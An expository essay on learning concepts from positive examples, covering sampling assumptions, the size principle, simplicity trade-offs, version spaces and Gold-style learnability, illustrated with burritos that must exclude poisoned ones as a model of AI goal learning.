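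Navarro and colleagues estimated t separately for each person and each task, and the estimates varied widely around these averages, from 0, where extra examples made no difference, to 1. Most were low. Two people with t at 0.02 and 0.47 judged the bacterium very similarly after three examples because their priors also differed, which offset the difference in t. After ten examples, their judgments differed greatly. A test of a system's concept after a few examples could therefore miss its sampling assumption, which shows up only in how the concept changes as more examples arrive.

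The second experiment also varied the story. Some people read that a local guide had given them delicious fruit, and others that they had collected the fruit themselves more or less at random. This made no detectable difference to t, but the groups had only eight and twelve people, and Navarro and colleagues think the hint was too subtle. This and the bird experiments suggest that people adjust to the sampling process when someone makes it obvious, but often overlook it otherwise. Users who choose examples for a machine may also not realize that how they choose them matters.

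### Examples from a teacher

A good teacher prefers examples that will lead the learner to the right concept, rather than choosing at random. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) models this as a separate kind of sampling, in which the learner knows how the teacher chooses and interprets the examples accordingly. Because the teacher's best choices and the learner's best interpretations depend on each other, the model starts with random sampling and recalculates each in turn until neither changes.

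Suppose there are three kinds of burrito (bean, cheese and chicken) and two equally probable concepts, "vegetarian burritos" and "all burritos". The learner sees one example, a bean burrito.

1. If the example is a random draw, it has a probability of 1/2 under "vegetarian burritos" and 1/3 under "all burritos". The learner therefore gives "vegetarian burritos" a probability of 0.6.
2. A teacher who wants to convey "all burritos" would see that bean and cheese burritos point the learner the wrong way, while a chicken burrito settles the matter. If the teacher picks each kind in proportion to how much it helps, the probability of a bean burrito under "all burritos" falls from 0.33 to 0.22.
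3. A learner who expects this takes the bean burrito as stronger evidence for "vegetarian burritos" and raises its probability to 0.69.
4. The teacher can then rely even more on the chicken burrito, and the learner can draw an even stronger conclusion from its absence. The probability rises to 0.72 in the next round and settles at 0.75.

Shafto and colleagues' model has a parameter for how strongly the teacher prefers helpful examples. At zero, the teacher chooses at random among the correct examples, which is the same as ordinary sampling. They used a value of 1, as in this case.

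In an experiment with 73 students, some played the teacher and marked points to show where a rectangle was. On the trials with two points, 87% of the points inside the rectangle were in its corners, after adjusting for area, and 97% of the points outside it were close to its edge. Students who guessed the rectangle from points supposedly chosen by a teacher drew it tightly, with the points near its corners. Students who chose two points themselves and then found out whether they were inside drew it less tightly. The two groups also saw different points, so believing that a teacher chose them may not explain the whole difference.

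When a helpful teacher can give only two positive examples, the learner should therefore infer the smallest rectangle that contains them. This is Tenenbaum's MIN rule, which is too strict for random examples but correct for examples that mark the limits. A learner with this model would also avoid the salt mistake, because it would recognise 1 gram and 3 grams as the ends of the range.

### A robot that wrongly assumes a teacher

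The danger is that the user may not be teaching at all. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that knows walking on the pavement is allowed and has to work out whether walking on the grass is too, by watching a person walk to a goal. If grass were allowed, a person who just wanted to get there would use either route, while someone who wanted to teach the robot would deliberately walk on the grass.

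Suppose the robot initially considers it equally likely that grass is allowed or forbidden, and the person takes the pavement. If the robot assumes that the person is just walking, the probability that grass is forbidden rises to two thirds. If the robot assumes that the person is teaching, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden. When the person is in fact just walking, this certainty has no basis, and the robot has learned a rule that is too narrow.

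Milli and Dragan prove a general result about such cases. They consider any task in which the person and the robot share the same payoff, and rank the four combinations from best to worst, allowing for ties:

1. The person teaches, and the robot assumes teaching.
2. The person teaches, but the robot assumes ordinary behaviour.
3. The person behaves ordinarily, and the robot assumes so.
4. The person behaves ordinarily, but the robot assumes teaching.

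The proof has three steps. Whatever the person does, the robot does best when it correctly assumes how the person is behaving, so the first combination is at least as good as the second, and the third is at least as good as the fourth. Teaching, by definition, helps a robot that assumes ordinary behaviour at least as much as ordinary behaviour does, so the second is at least as good as the third.

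The result means that a robot that assumes ordinary behaviour has the better worst case. Wrongly assuming ordinary behaviour could still reduce performance more than wrongly assuming teaching, since the gap between the first two combinations could be larger than the gap between the last two. If most users teach, a robot that expects teaching could do better on average. The definition of teaching also excludes some well-meaning users. Someone who marks the limits of acceptable salt for a learner that expects random examples may mislead it more than someone who grabs two burritos without thinking.

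Milli and Dragan then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Half of them knew that a learner would watch their route to find out which colours were safe. As expected, the robot that assumed people were teaching did badly with those who weren't. But even with people who were trying to teach, it was slightly less accurate than the robot that didn't assume teaching, though the difference could be due to chance. Its model of teaching came from cognitive science, and researchers had already fitted that model to data from these same people.

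Part of the reason is that people teach inconsistently. The teaching model described behaviour better than the model of ordinary behaviour for only 70% of the people trying to teach. In simulations with this mixture of the two kinds of behaviour, the robot that assumed teaching lost about ten percentage points of accuracy, and the other robot lost almost nothing. This loss was too small to explain the result with real people, so they must also have departed from the teaching model in other ways.

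Assuming a blend of teaching and ordinary behaviour let the robot predict people's moves much better, but didn't improve its conclusions about the tiles either. Milli and Dragan show that better predictions can even make conclusions worse. A model can become more accurate overall by better predicting unambiguous behaviour, while becoming less accurate about the ambiguous behaviour that the robot has to interpret.

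This is a reason to be wary of the tight boundaries that a teaching model produces for learned goals. Those boundaries are correct if the user deliberately marked the concept's limits, but if the user only picked some typical burritos, the boundaries make an already narrow concept narrower.

### Whether the examples reveal how someone chose them

Ideally, a learner would work out the sampling process for itself. Gweon and colleagues give a formula for doing this at the same time as learning the concept. Let b be the share of blue balls in the box, and let a be the initial probability that the experimenter is choosing only balls that squeak, rather than choosing at random from the whole box. If all the balls squeak, the probability of drawing n blue ones is about b<sup>n</sup> in both cases. If only the blue balls squeak, the probability is 1 when she chooses squeaky balls and b<sup>n</sup>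 when she chooses at random. The evidence for "all balls squeak" over "only blue balls squeak" is therefore

b<sup>n</sup> / (a + (1 − a)b<sup>n</sup>)

When a is 0.5, drawing three blue balls from a box that is one quarter blue gives a ratio of 0.03, which strongly favours "only blue balls squeak". If the box is three quarters blue, the ratio is 0.59, which is weak evidence. The draw also gives the learner evidence about how the experimenter chooses balls. If the two hypotheses about squeaking are equally probable at first, drawing three blue balls from the mostly yellow box is about 32 times as probable if she is choosing squeaky balls as if she is choosing at random.

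The infants' behaviour matched this formula, but it also matched the simpler theory that infants always assume strong sampling. Gweon and colleagues could rule out only the theory that infants always assume weak sampling.

The same approach works for the number game. Suppose a learner thinks there is a 50% chance that all four examples were drawn at random from the concept, and a 50% chance that someone picked all four regardless of the concept and then labelled them. The numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64 still favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" by a factor of 2,450, almost as much as under pure strong sampling. Four numbers picked regardless of the concept would rarely all belong to a small one, so a run of positive examples is evidence that they were drawn from the concept. The learner therefore hardly needs to know how the examples were chosen, as long as these are the only two possibilities.

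Davis and Marcus (2014), in *The Hypothesis Space in Gweon, Tenenbaum, and Schulz (2010)*, call it arbitrary to consider only two sampling processes when there are many more. For example, a baby might just as reasonably wonder whether the experimenter picked the yellow ball by the same rule as the blue ones, in which case it should squeak too. By combining a few such questions, they arrive at 43 distinct explanations of what the baby saw, and thousands of defensible models that each include some of these explanations and omit others. They see no principled reason why a baby would consider only the explanations in the formula. The objection doesn't undermine the experimental results, but it applies to any system that has to guess how its users chose their examples.

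Some of these explanations make nearly the same predictions, so more examples can't separate them. Suppose the learner in the bean burrito example thinks it equally likely that the burritos are independent draws and that they all come from one shop with a single kind of burrito. Under "bean burritos", every example is certain to contain beans. Under "burritos", there is still a one in eight chance that they all come from one shop and that it sells bean burritos. The likelihood ratio in favor of "bean burritos" therefore never exceeds 8, however many bean burritos the learner sees.

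Overcoming this limit requires information from outside the examples. The babies could see through the window how many balls of each colour were in the box, and a learner that knew its burritos came from 20 different shops could rule out the single-shop explanation. Designers could provide such information by recording the source of each example, or by drawing the examples at random from a list and telling the learner so. But the examples would then be a random sample only of what was on the list. A list of burritos that people have sold would contain hardly any poisoned ones, and none of the strange new kinds that only a very capable system could make.

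## How size is measured and weighed against simplicity

Even if users could draw examples at random from the true concept, the learner would still have to work out which of two concepts is smaller. In the number game, it can count the members. But burritos differ in weight, shape, ingredients and many other ways, so two sensible ways of measuring the same set can give very different sizes. The smaller concept also usually takes longer to describe, so the learner has to weigh the advantage of a smaller size against the loss of simplicity.

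### Different measures, different sizes

Suppose a learner sees five cubes with sides between 1 and 2 metres long and considers two hypotheses, "sides from 1 to 2 metres" and "sides from 1 to 3 metres". Measured by side length, the second hypothesis is twice as large as the first. Measured by volume, the hypotheses cover 1 to 8 and 1 to 27 cubic metres, so the second is 26/7, or about 3.7, times as large. The five examples therefore favour the narrower hypothesis by a factor of 32 if the learner measures side length and about 700 if it measures volume.

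The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives a similar puzzle, adapted from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 foot. The probability that a cube has a side shorter than half a foot is 1/2 if all side lengths are equally probable, 1/4 if all face areas are, and 1/8 if all volumes are.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to solve such puzzles by requiring the same answer for every equivalent version of a problem. If nothing favours one unit of length over another, for example, only ratios should matter, so "1 to 2 metres" should be the same size as "2 to 4 metres". On this scale, "1 to 3 metres" is about 1.6 times as large as "1 to 2 metres", whether the learner measures sides or volumes. But not every problem has a single answer of this kind. On a scale of ratios, any range that goes down to zero is infinitely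 large, so the scale can't be used to answer the question about the factory.

The choice of scale can determine whether a learned goal is too broad. Taylor and colleagues worried about a system that makes extremely tiny screwdrivers. Suppose six example screwdrivers, all of the same shape, are between 10 and 30 centimetres long, and the learner applies the scale-free formula for ranges to a screwdriver that is 1 millimetre long. If it measures length, the tiny screwdriver has a probability of 0.13 of belonging to the concept. If it measures volume, the probability is 0.83, because the smallest example is already close to zero compared with the largest. If it measures ratios, the probability is about 1 in 3,800. (The formula's prior also changes with the scale, which accounts for part of the difference.)

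### Rare harms barely affect size

When the examples are random draws, the source they come from determines the right measure. Suppose users take burritos from a source one at a time and keep those that fit the concept. The base distribution is how often each kind turns up in the source. If half of the burritos in the source fit the concept, a kind that fits and makes up 1% of the source makes up 2% of the burritos users keep.

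In general, the probability of an example under a concept is the example's share of the base distribution divided by the concept's share. The example's share is the same under every hypothesis that contains it, so it cancels when the learner compares two such hypotheses. A concept's size is therefore the share of the base distribution that it covers. This solves the cube problem, because the fraction of a factory's cubes with sides between 1 and 2 metres is the same whether someone measures their sides or their volumes.

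Unfortunately, it also makes the size principle nearly useless against rare dangers, even those that do sometimes turn up in restaurants. If one burrito in ten million is poisoned, five safe examples raise the odds of "unpoisoned burrito" over "burrito" by only about 5 parts in ten million. Doubling the odds would take about 7 million safe burritos.

The same five examples can give much stronger evidence about common, harmless ingredients. If a third of all burritos contain chicken and none of the five does, they favour "burrito without chicken" over "burrito" by a factor of 7.6. The learner would therefore start to exclude chicken long before it excluded poison. This isn't a mistake in its reasoning, because anyone would expect five burritos without poison whether or not the concept includes poisoned ones. But how often an ingredient appears in the source has little to do with how harmful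 it is, and a system that searches for things to make may find kinds that the source hardly ever contained.

Users could choose a source with more poisoned burritos. If a tenth of its burritos were poisoned and the users discarded those, 50 safe examples would favour "unpoisoned burrito" over "burrito" by a factor of about 190. But somebody would have to think of poison to add it to the source, and they could then show the learner one poisoned burrito labelled "no" instead.

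### Counting every possible burrito equally

Designers could instead have the learner count every possible burrito once, however rarely people make it. Most ways of arranging the atoms in a filling are presumably not safe to eat. If only one possible burrito in a thousand were safe, five safe examples would favour "safe burrito" over "burrito" by a factor of 10<sup>15</sup>.

The formula for ranges already does something similar. It treats equal intervals of toxin level as equal in size, even if no burrito in the source has had those levels. This is why a learner using the formula can reject a much higher level after a few examples, although the base distribution provides almost no reason to.

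However, it isn't clear what counts as one possible burrito. If the learner counts arrangements of atoms, nearly all may be inedible, but if it counts recipes that use ordinary kitchen ingredients, nearly all are safe. Physics has a similar problem with counting the ways particles can occupy states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that one way of counting works for photons, another for electrons, and a third for no known particle. Physicists could not have worked out by reasoning alone which possibilities to treat as equal.

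Counting such finely detailed possibilities also gives an enormous advantage to concepts that include only exact copies of the examples. Suppose a catalogue contains a million possible burritos, of which a thousand are safe. Five safe examples favour "one of these five" over "safe burrito" by a factor of 200<sup>5</sup>, or 320 billion, and only the prior can prevent the learner from choosing the narrower concept.

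Sanjana and Tenenbaum faced the same problem in *Bayesian Models of Inductive Generalization*, which models how people reason about animals. People learned that certain mammals could catch an invented disease and judged whether horses could catch it too. The model grouped ten mammals into a tree of 19 clusters, ranging from single species to all ten, and allowed a hypothesis to combine up to three clusters. Combinations are useful because a disease might affect two unrelated groups, but they also mean that the smallest hypothesis that fits the examples is often just a list of the example species. The prior probability of a hypothesis therefore falls by a constant factor for each extra cluster.

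The result depends on the size of the penalty for a second cluster. Suppose chimps and squirrels can catch the disease. These two examples are 25 times as likely under "chimps and squirrels" as under "all ten mammals". If the penalty is a factor of 10, "chimps and squirrels" is still 2.5 times as probable, but if it is a factor of 100, "all ten mammals" is 4 times as probable.

Sanjana and Tenenbaum chose the penalty that best matched people's judgments, and the best value for their own experiment differed from the best value for two older data sets. The experiment therefore gives a designer no general rule for how heavily to penalise a list, but it does support the size principle. Its 24 participants thought horses slightly less likely to catch a disease after reading about three sick chimps than after reading about one, and the same was true of the four other species tested this way.

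### What an extra clause costs

A common way to set the penalty is to measure simplicity and size in the same unit, the bit. The minimum description length principle favours the rule that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the rule and to encode the examples with its help. In Bayesian terms, each extra bit in a rule halves its prior probability, and each bit the rule saves in describing the examples doubles its likelihood.

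Suppose that adding "but not poisonous" makes a rule 20 bits longer, and therefore about a million times less probable before any examples. If the clause halves the size of the concept, each example doubles the longer rule's probability relative to the shorter one, so the two are equally probable after 20 examples. A clause that removes less of the concept needs many more examples.

| Share of the concept that the clause removes | Bits gained per example | Examples needed to repay 20 bits |
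|---|---|---|
| Half | 1 | 20 |
| 1% | 0.0145 | about 1,400 |
| One in ten million | 0.00000014 | about 139 million |

A shorter clause doesn't help much with rare harms. If one burrito in ten million is poisoned, it would take about 14 million examples for the size principle to outweigh the added complexity of "but not poisonous", even if the clause were only 2 bits long.

Hsu and Chater (2010), in *The Logical Problem of Language Acquisition*, made the same calculation for English grammar. They compare a more detailed rule to an efficient appliance, which costs more to buy but saves money with each use. A child hears "I gave some money to the museum", "I gave the museum some money" and "I donated some money to the museum", and has to learn that "I donated the museum some money" is wrong, usually without anyone saying so. The burrito example raises the same problem. Linguists have long debated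 how a child who hears only correct sentences can abandon a rule that is too broad. Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2013), in *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered*, also look to simplicity for an answer.

Hsu and Chater estimated that a special rule for "donate" adds about 45 bits to the grammar. Without this rule, a learner expects "donate" to behave like "give" and appear mostly in the form "donated the museum some money", so each "donated to" takes extra bits to describe. The rule saves 2.6 to 4.9 bits per use, depending on the collection of texts, which offsets the added 45 bits after 9 to 17 uses. A child would hear "donate" that many times in about a year.

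Another rule concerns "wanna". English speakers say "Which team do you wanna beat?" but not "Which team do you wanna win?" The rule that forbids the second question takes 158 bits to encode and saves only 0.03 to 0.4 bits per use, presumably because people often say "want to" in full. The savings would take 386 to 5,694 uses to match the length of the rule, and such questions are so rare that an ideal learner would need between 300 and 21,000 years to hear enough of them.

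People do learn this rule, so they must have some other source of information or represent the rule differently. For example, if the ban on "wanna" followed from a more general rule, many more sentences would provide evidence for it. The exact figures also depend on how Hsu and Chater represent the grammar. A larger estimate of its total size roughly doubles the number of uses needed, but the contrast between the two rules is far too large for that to explain. The learner expects to hear "donated the museum" often, so it quickly notices that the phrase is missing. A poisoned burrito is more like the forbidden "wanna", because its absence is hardly surprising.

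### When a concept ties with its copies

The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov developed a very general version of this trade-off in the 1970s but published little about it. *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) reconstructs it from sources including short abstracts, other people's accounts and a photograph of a blackboard. Kolmogorov described an object in two parts. The first is the shortest program that produces some set containing the object, and the second is the object's position in that set, which takes log<sub>2</sub> N bits if the set has N members. A set is a good model of the object if the two parts together are about as short as the object's shortest possible description.

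By this standard, the set that contains only the object is always a good model. The first part of its description is long, but the second part takes no bits. Semenov and colleagues call such a description "too specific" because it treats random details as part of the pattern. For a learner with one example burrito, this set is the concept "exact copies of this burrito".

The concepts in between can tie as well. *Algorithmic Statistics* points out that one can divide any set into 2<sup>d</sup> pieces and name the piece that contains the object. This adds about d bits to the first part of the description and takes d bits off the second.

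More examples break most of these ties. Suppose the learner divides the catalogue's thousand safe burritos into eight equal, arbitrary groups, so that naming a group takes 3 bits. With one example, naming its group saves the same 3 bits in describing the example. With five examples, it saves 15 bits, but only if all five are in the same group, which would happen by chance one time in 4,096.

A list of the five examples does better than that, because it fits them by design. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose five burritos from a thousand, so naming one such list takes about 43 bits. The list reduces the concept's size from 1,000 to 5, which saves about 38 bits over five examples. The learner therefore still prefers "safe burrito" to the list, but only by about 5 bits, which makes it about 26 times as probable.

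Kolmogorov's approach breaks ties in favour of the set with the shortest program. This suits a statistician separating pattern from noise, but among the tied concepts it picks the simplest and largest, the opposite of what a cautious learner needs. Such ties are normal. *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (2024) shows that size and complexity trade off evenly for every string of data, except those that share a lot of information with a particular sequence that no program can compute. It concludes that such methods must limit which sets they consider.

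People seem to impose such limits when they learn words. Xu and Tenenbaum imagine a child who hears the word "dog" applied to a Dalmatian called Max. The word could mean "all dogs except Labradors", which is smaller than "all dogs" and so has a higher likelihood. One proposal is that children expect nouns to name the branches of a taxonomy, which rules this meaning out. But "burritos except poisoned ones" has the same form as "dogs except Labradors". A learner that dismissed arbitrary exceptions would dismiss the one its designers want, unless it already treated "safe to eat" as a natural category. In that case, the learner would favor the narrower concept mostly because of its prior and very little because of the concept's size.

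### The four numbers again

These trade-offs also affect Arbital's example, in which 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to the concept and 4, 14 and 28 don't. In the original, the learner chooses which numbers to ask about, so the size principle doesn't apply. Suppose instead that the four positive examples are random draws. The negative examples don't matter here, because all the rules below exclude even numbers.

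"All odd numbers" also needs an upper limit, since nobody can pick from infinitely many whole numbers with equal probability. The table uses 100.

| Rule | Members | Likelihood, compared with the rule above |
|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers up to 100 | 50 | |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | about 950 times as high |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 2.7 times as high |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 9.4 times as high |

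The ratio for the first step is large, but it depends on the upper limit. Raising the limit from 100 to 1,000 would increase it from 950 to 9.5 million. Adding "from 3 to 19" also makes the rule longer. Suppose the learner gives the plain rule "odd numbers" one share of the prior and divides an equal share evenly among the 1,275 possible ranges of odd numbers up to 100. Then "odd numbers from 3 to 19" ends up slightly less probable than "odd numbers", despite the factor of 950.

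Averaging over hypotheses helps here because other ranges, such as "1 to 21", also contain the four examples, and together the ranges that fit are about 4.5 times as probable as "odd numbers". A fifth example between 3 and 19 would also make "odd numbers from 3 to 19" by itself about 4 times as probable as "odd numbers".

In the second step, the primes gain only about 1.5 bits. The learner favors them if it can describe "prime" almost as briefly as "odd", but not if it has to define "prime" using division and remainders. Whether it treats 9 and 15 as probably part of the concept therefore depends on its vocabulary. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had a similar difficulty when he used a formal language to calculate how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, because the result depended on which language he used.

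The size principle favours the list of four numbers over "primes from 3 to 19" by 3.2 bits. But there are 35 ways to choose four of the seven primes, so specifying one of them takes 5.1 bits, and "primes from 3 to 19" remains 3.7 times as probable as the list. The list would be more probable if the prior penalised it by less than 3.2 bits. The size principle can therefore give strong evidence against a very broad rule, but with four examples the choice between narrow rules depends on the prior.

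### Rules that the learner cannot express

All of these comparisons assume realizability, meaning that the true concept is in the hypothesis space. Suppose the true concept is "primes from 3 to 19", but the learner's only hypotheses are ranges of odd numbers. Once it has seen 3 and 19, every hypothesis that fits also contains 9 and 15, so the learner is wrongly certain that both belong. Further examples won't change this, because every prime from 3 to 19 is also in those ranges.

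When the true concept isn't among the available hypotheses, the learned concept tends to be too broad. Random examples eventually rule out every hypothesis that is too narrow, so the size principle leads the learner to the smallest available concept that contains the true one. The learner then wrongly accepts everything in that concept that falls outside the true one. It detects a problem only if no hypothesis fits the examples.

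One way to avoid missing hypotheses is to let the learner build its own. *Bootstrapping in a language of thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2012) does this in a model of how children learn what number words mean. The model's hypotheses are short computer programs that take a set of objects and return a number word. It builds them from basic operations, such as checking whether a set has exactly one member or removing some of its members. A prior favours simple programs, and a version of the size principle penalises those whose predictions are too broad.

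Like children, the model first learned the meanings of a few small numbers and then suddenly learned the rest of its counting list. It could also express unusual systems, such as one that starts again after ten, so that "eleven" means one. It learned ordinary counting because the evidence and its prior favored it, and it learned the unusual systems when the examples supported them. A small set of basic operations can therefore produce a very large hypothesis space. But Piantadosi and colleagues still had to choose those operations, which determine both what the model can express and which programs count as simple.

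More ways of combining features can't make up for a missing feature. If a learner sees only the shapes of burritos, "not poisonous" isn't in its hypothesis space. Any safe example that makes it more confident that a wholesome burrito fits the goal will raise its confidence equally for a poisoned burrito of the same shape.

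## Version spaces and learners that ask when unsure

The size principle only moves probability from larger hypotheses to smaller ones, and its results depend on how someone picked the examples. An older machine learning method uses no probabilities. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits all the labelled examples so far, a set called the version space. If all of these hypotheses include a new burrito, the learner accepts it. If only some do, the learner can refuse the burrito or ask a person.

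### Candidate elimination on three items

Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, introduced a procedure for finding this set and discussed its use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules about chemical spectroscopy. A version space can be far too large to list, so the procedure, called candidate elimination, stores only its two boundaries. The specific boundary contains the fitting hypotheses that accept as little as possible, and the general boundary those that accept as much as possible. Every other fitting hypothesis lies between the two, as Mitchell explains in his textbook slides.

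Suppose a learner sees three items.

| Item | Wrapper | Filling | Served | Toxin | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tortilla | beans | hot | no | yes |
| 2 | tortilla | chicken | hot | no | yes |
| 3 | pita | chicken | hot | no | no |

Each of the four properties has two possible values, so there are 16 kinds of item. A hypothesis is a list of required values, such as "tortilla, hot", and it covers every item that has all of them. A hypothesis can require either value of each property or leave that property open, which makes 81 hypotheses, and adding "nothing counts" brings the total to 82.

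1. At the start, the specific boundary is "nothing counts" and the general boundary is "everything counts".
2. Item 1 counts, so the specific boundary has to expand just enough to include it. It becomes "tortilla, beans, hot, no toxin".
3. Item 2 also counts but contains chicken. The specific boundary drops its condition about the filling and becomes "tortilla, hot, no toxin".
4. Item 3 doesn't count, so the general boundary has to shrink just enough to exclude it. A single new condition could do this in four ways: "tortilla", "beans", "cold" or "toxin". But "beans" would exclude item 2, and "cold" or "toxin" would exclude both good items. The general boundary therefore becomes "tortilla".

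Four hypotheses remain: "tortilla", "tortilla, hot", "tortilla, no toxin" and "tortilla, hot, no toxin". They differ on whether to include cold burritos and poisoned ones, which the examples leave open. A learner that chose the shortest rule would choose "tortilla" and accept poisoned burritos.

### Why the smallest hypothesis is safe

A learner that uses the specific boundary as its goal makes no false acceptances, provided that three assumptions hold. The true concept has to be in the hypothesis space, the labels have to be right, and the hypothesis space has to be closed under intersection. This last condition means that whenever we take some of the hypotheses, the items that all of them accept also form a hypothesis. The burrito rules satisfy it. For example, the items that both "tortilla, hot" and "tortilla, no toxin" accept are the ones that "tortilla, hot, no toxin" accepts. The proof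 is short:

1. Take all the hypotheses that contain every positive example. The true concept is one of them, because it is in the hypothesis space and the labels are right.
2. Now take the items that all these hypotheses accept. Since the space is closed under intersection, these items form a hypothesis too. It contains every positive example and lies inside every other hypothesis that does, so it is the smallest consistent hypothesis.
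3. It therefore lies inside the true concept, and everything it accepts really counts.

The proof doesn't depend on how the examples were chosen. They could all come from one shop, or a teacher could have picked them to mark the limits. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) points out that the negative examples don't affect the hypothesis this method produces either.

Correct labels matter a great deal, however, because a single poisoned burrito marked "yes" makes the learner drop "no toxin" from its conditions. Sharma and Sun give the example of a weak student who studies a small part of the syllabus and passes because the questions happen to come from that part. It is not safe to generalize from that student's "yes."

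The guarantee can also hold without being useful. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) includes an intersection-closed space that contains every concept with at most some fixed number of members. In that space, the smallest consistent hypothesis is again just a list of the examples.

### Smaller is not the same as inside

The proof requires a hypothesis that is contained in all the others, and the smallest hypothesis may not be. Suppose a learner in the number game sees 2 and 8 and considers only "powers of two" and "even numbers". The size principle favours "powers of two" by a factor of 51, but that hypothesis includes 1, which is odd. If the true concept is "even numbers", a learner that chooses the smaller hypothesis will wrongly accept 1.

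Averaging doesn't fix this. If the two hypotheses start out equally probable, the number 1 has a generalization probability of 0.98 after the examples 2 and 8, and 0.997 if the next example is 32. A learner with a cutoff of 0.99 would then accept 1. If the examples are random even numbers, all three will be powers of two only about once in 600 times, but a user who likes round binary numbers could easily pick them.

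According to a theorem by Balas Natarajan that Sharma and Sun cite, a learner that must choose one hypothesis can avoid false acceptances only if one of the hypotheses that fit the examples always lies inside all the others. The hypothesis space also can't be too flexible, in a sense explained below. Neither of the two number rules lies inside the other, so choosing "powers of two" risks wrongly accepting 1, and choosing "even numbers" risks wrongly accepting 6.

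A learner that doesn't have to choose one hypothesis can avoid the problem by accepting only what all its hypotheses accept. After seeing 2 and 8, it would accept 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, which is safe under either rule. The proof then no longer needs its first two steps, except for the requirement that the true concept is among the hypotheses. But this approach can exclude a lot.

### How many examples it takes to stop refusing good items

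For ranges and rectangles, we can calculate how many examples the learner needs. Suppose each item has d measurements, such as weight and salt, and the true concept sets a lower and an upper limit for each. The concept is then a box with 2d sides. The learner uses the smallest box that contains the examples. This box lies inside the true box, so the learner's only errors are false refusals.

To limit these to a share ε of good items, imagine a thin strip just inside each side of the true box, wide enough to contain a share ε/2d of the good items. If at least one example falls in every strip, the learner's box reaches into all of them, so it misses at most a share ε in total. The probability that n random examples all miss a particular strip is at most e<sup>−nε/2d</sup>, and the probability that they miss at least one of the 2d strips is at most 2d times that. To keep this below p, it is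 enough to have

n = (2d/ε) ln(2d/p)

examples. The class notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) give this result for two measurements. If ε and p are both 5%, the formula gives about 350 examples for two measurements and about 424,000 for 1,000.

These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. If the measurements vary evenly and independently, 350 examples leave an average false-refusal rate of only about 1% with two measurements, and about 39,000 examples bring the average down to 5% with 1,000. The general theory agrees that the logarithm is partly unnecessary. For any hypothesis space that is closed under intersection, *PAC Learning with Improvements* gives the required number of examples as roughly proportional to

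(1/ε)(V + ln(1/p))

where V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the hypothesis space is. It is the largest number of items that the hypotheses can sort into "yes" and "no" in every possible way, and for boxes it is 2d. *Refined Error Bounds* proves that the smallest consistent hypothesis always achieves this bound, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. So the number of examples has to grow in proportion to the number of measurements.

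This explains what goes wrong with the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers. If each scan contained 100,000 measurements that varied evenly and independently, the smallest box around all 10,000 scans would include only about two in every billion new screwdrivers. Real measurements are strongly correlated, so the true figure would be higher, but a system that works from raw scans would still refuse nearly everything. The system needs a much shorter list of measurements, and somebody or something has to decide to include toxin.

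Unlike the guarantee against false acceptances, these bounds need random examples. If all the burritos come from one shop, the smallest box is still safe, but it may refuse most of the burritos from other shops. Biased examples make this learner less useful but not less safe, whereas they can make a learner that uses the size principle either less useful or less safe.

### What positive examples alone can teach

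Positive examples can never contradict a guess that is too broad. In *Language Identification in the Limit*, E. Mark Gold (1967) studied what this means for learning languages. His learner hears correct sentences one at a time and guesses the language after each one. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes. The learner doesn't have to know when it has reached that point, as Wikipedia's *Algorithmic learning theory* notes.

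Gold found that even this modest kind of success is impossible for some simple collections of concepts. Suppose there are infinitely many possible burritos, and the candidate concepts are "all burritos" and every finite list of burritos. A difficult teacher can proceed as follows:

1. The teacher shows the same burrito again and again until the learner guesses that the concept is a list with only that burrito on it. The learner has to guess this eventually, or it would fail when the list really was the concept.
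2. The teacher adds a second burrito and repeats the two until the learner guesses the list of two.
3. The teacher continues in this way until, in the limit, every burrito has appeared.

The examples are then a complete presentation of "all burritos", but the learner has changed its guess infinitely many times. With negative examples, the learner could succeed by guessing "all burritos" until someone showed it a burrito that didn't count.

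Dana Angluin (1980), in *Inductive Inference of Formal Languages from Positive Data*, worked out which collections of concepts a learner can learn. Each concept needs a tell-tale, a finite set of its members that is not contained in any smaller candidate inside that concept. If the learner is a computer, it must also be able to find these sets. In the burrito table, items 1 and 2 are a tell-tale for "tortilla, hot, no toxin", because any hypothesis that contains both of them contains everything this one does. In Gold's collection, "all burritos" has no tell-tale, because any finite set of burritos is itself one of the candidate lists.

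Linguists drew a practical rule from this work, called the subset principle. When several hypotheses fit, the learner should choose one that has no other fitting hypothesis inside it. On the burrito table, this gives "tortilla, hot, no toxin". The subset principle resembles the size principle, but it compares hypotheses only when one lies inside the other. After 2 and 8, it doesn't rank "powers of two" against "even numbers", because 1 is a power of two but isn't even.

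Random sampling makes Gold's problem much easier, because his teacher can no longer choose the next example. Random examples from a short list soon repeat, so if they don't, the list becomes improbable. In the earlier catalogue with a thousand safe burritos, five different examples made "safe burrito" about 26 times as probable as the list of those five. On the same assumptions, 20 different examples would make it about 36 million times as probable as the list of those 20. The main benefit of the size principle's stronger assumption is that a learner can treat both an overly broad concept and a bare list as improbable, even though both fit the examples.

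### Learners that answer only when they know

A learner can ask about doubtful items instead of refusing them all. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a framework for this called KWIK. The learner receives items one at a time, in what may be the least helpful order. For each item it either gives an answer or replies "I don't know", in which case it is told the right answer. A single wrong answer makes the whole run a failure. The probability of failure must stay below a chosen limit, and the number of "I don't know" replies must also stay below some bound.

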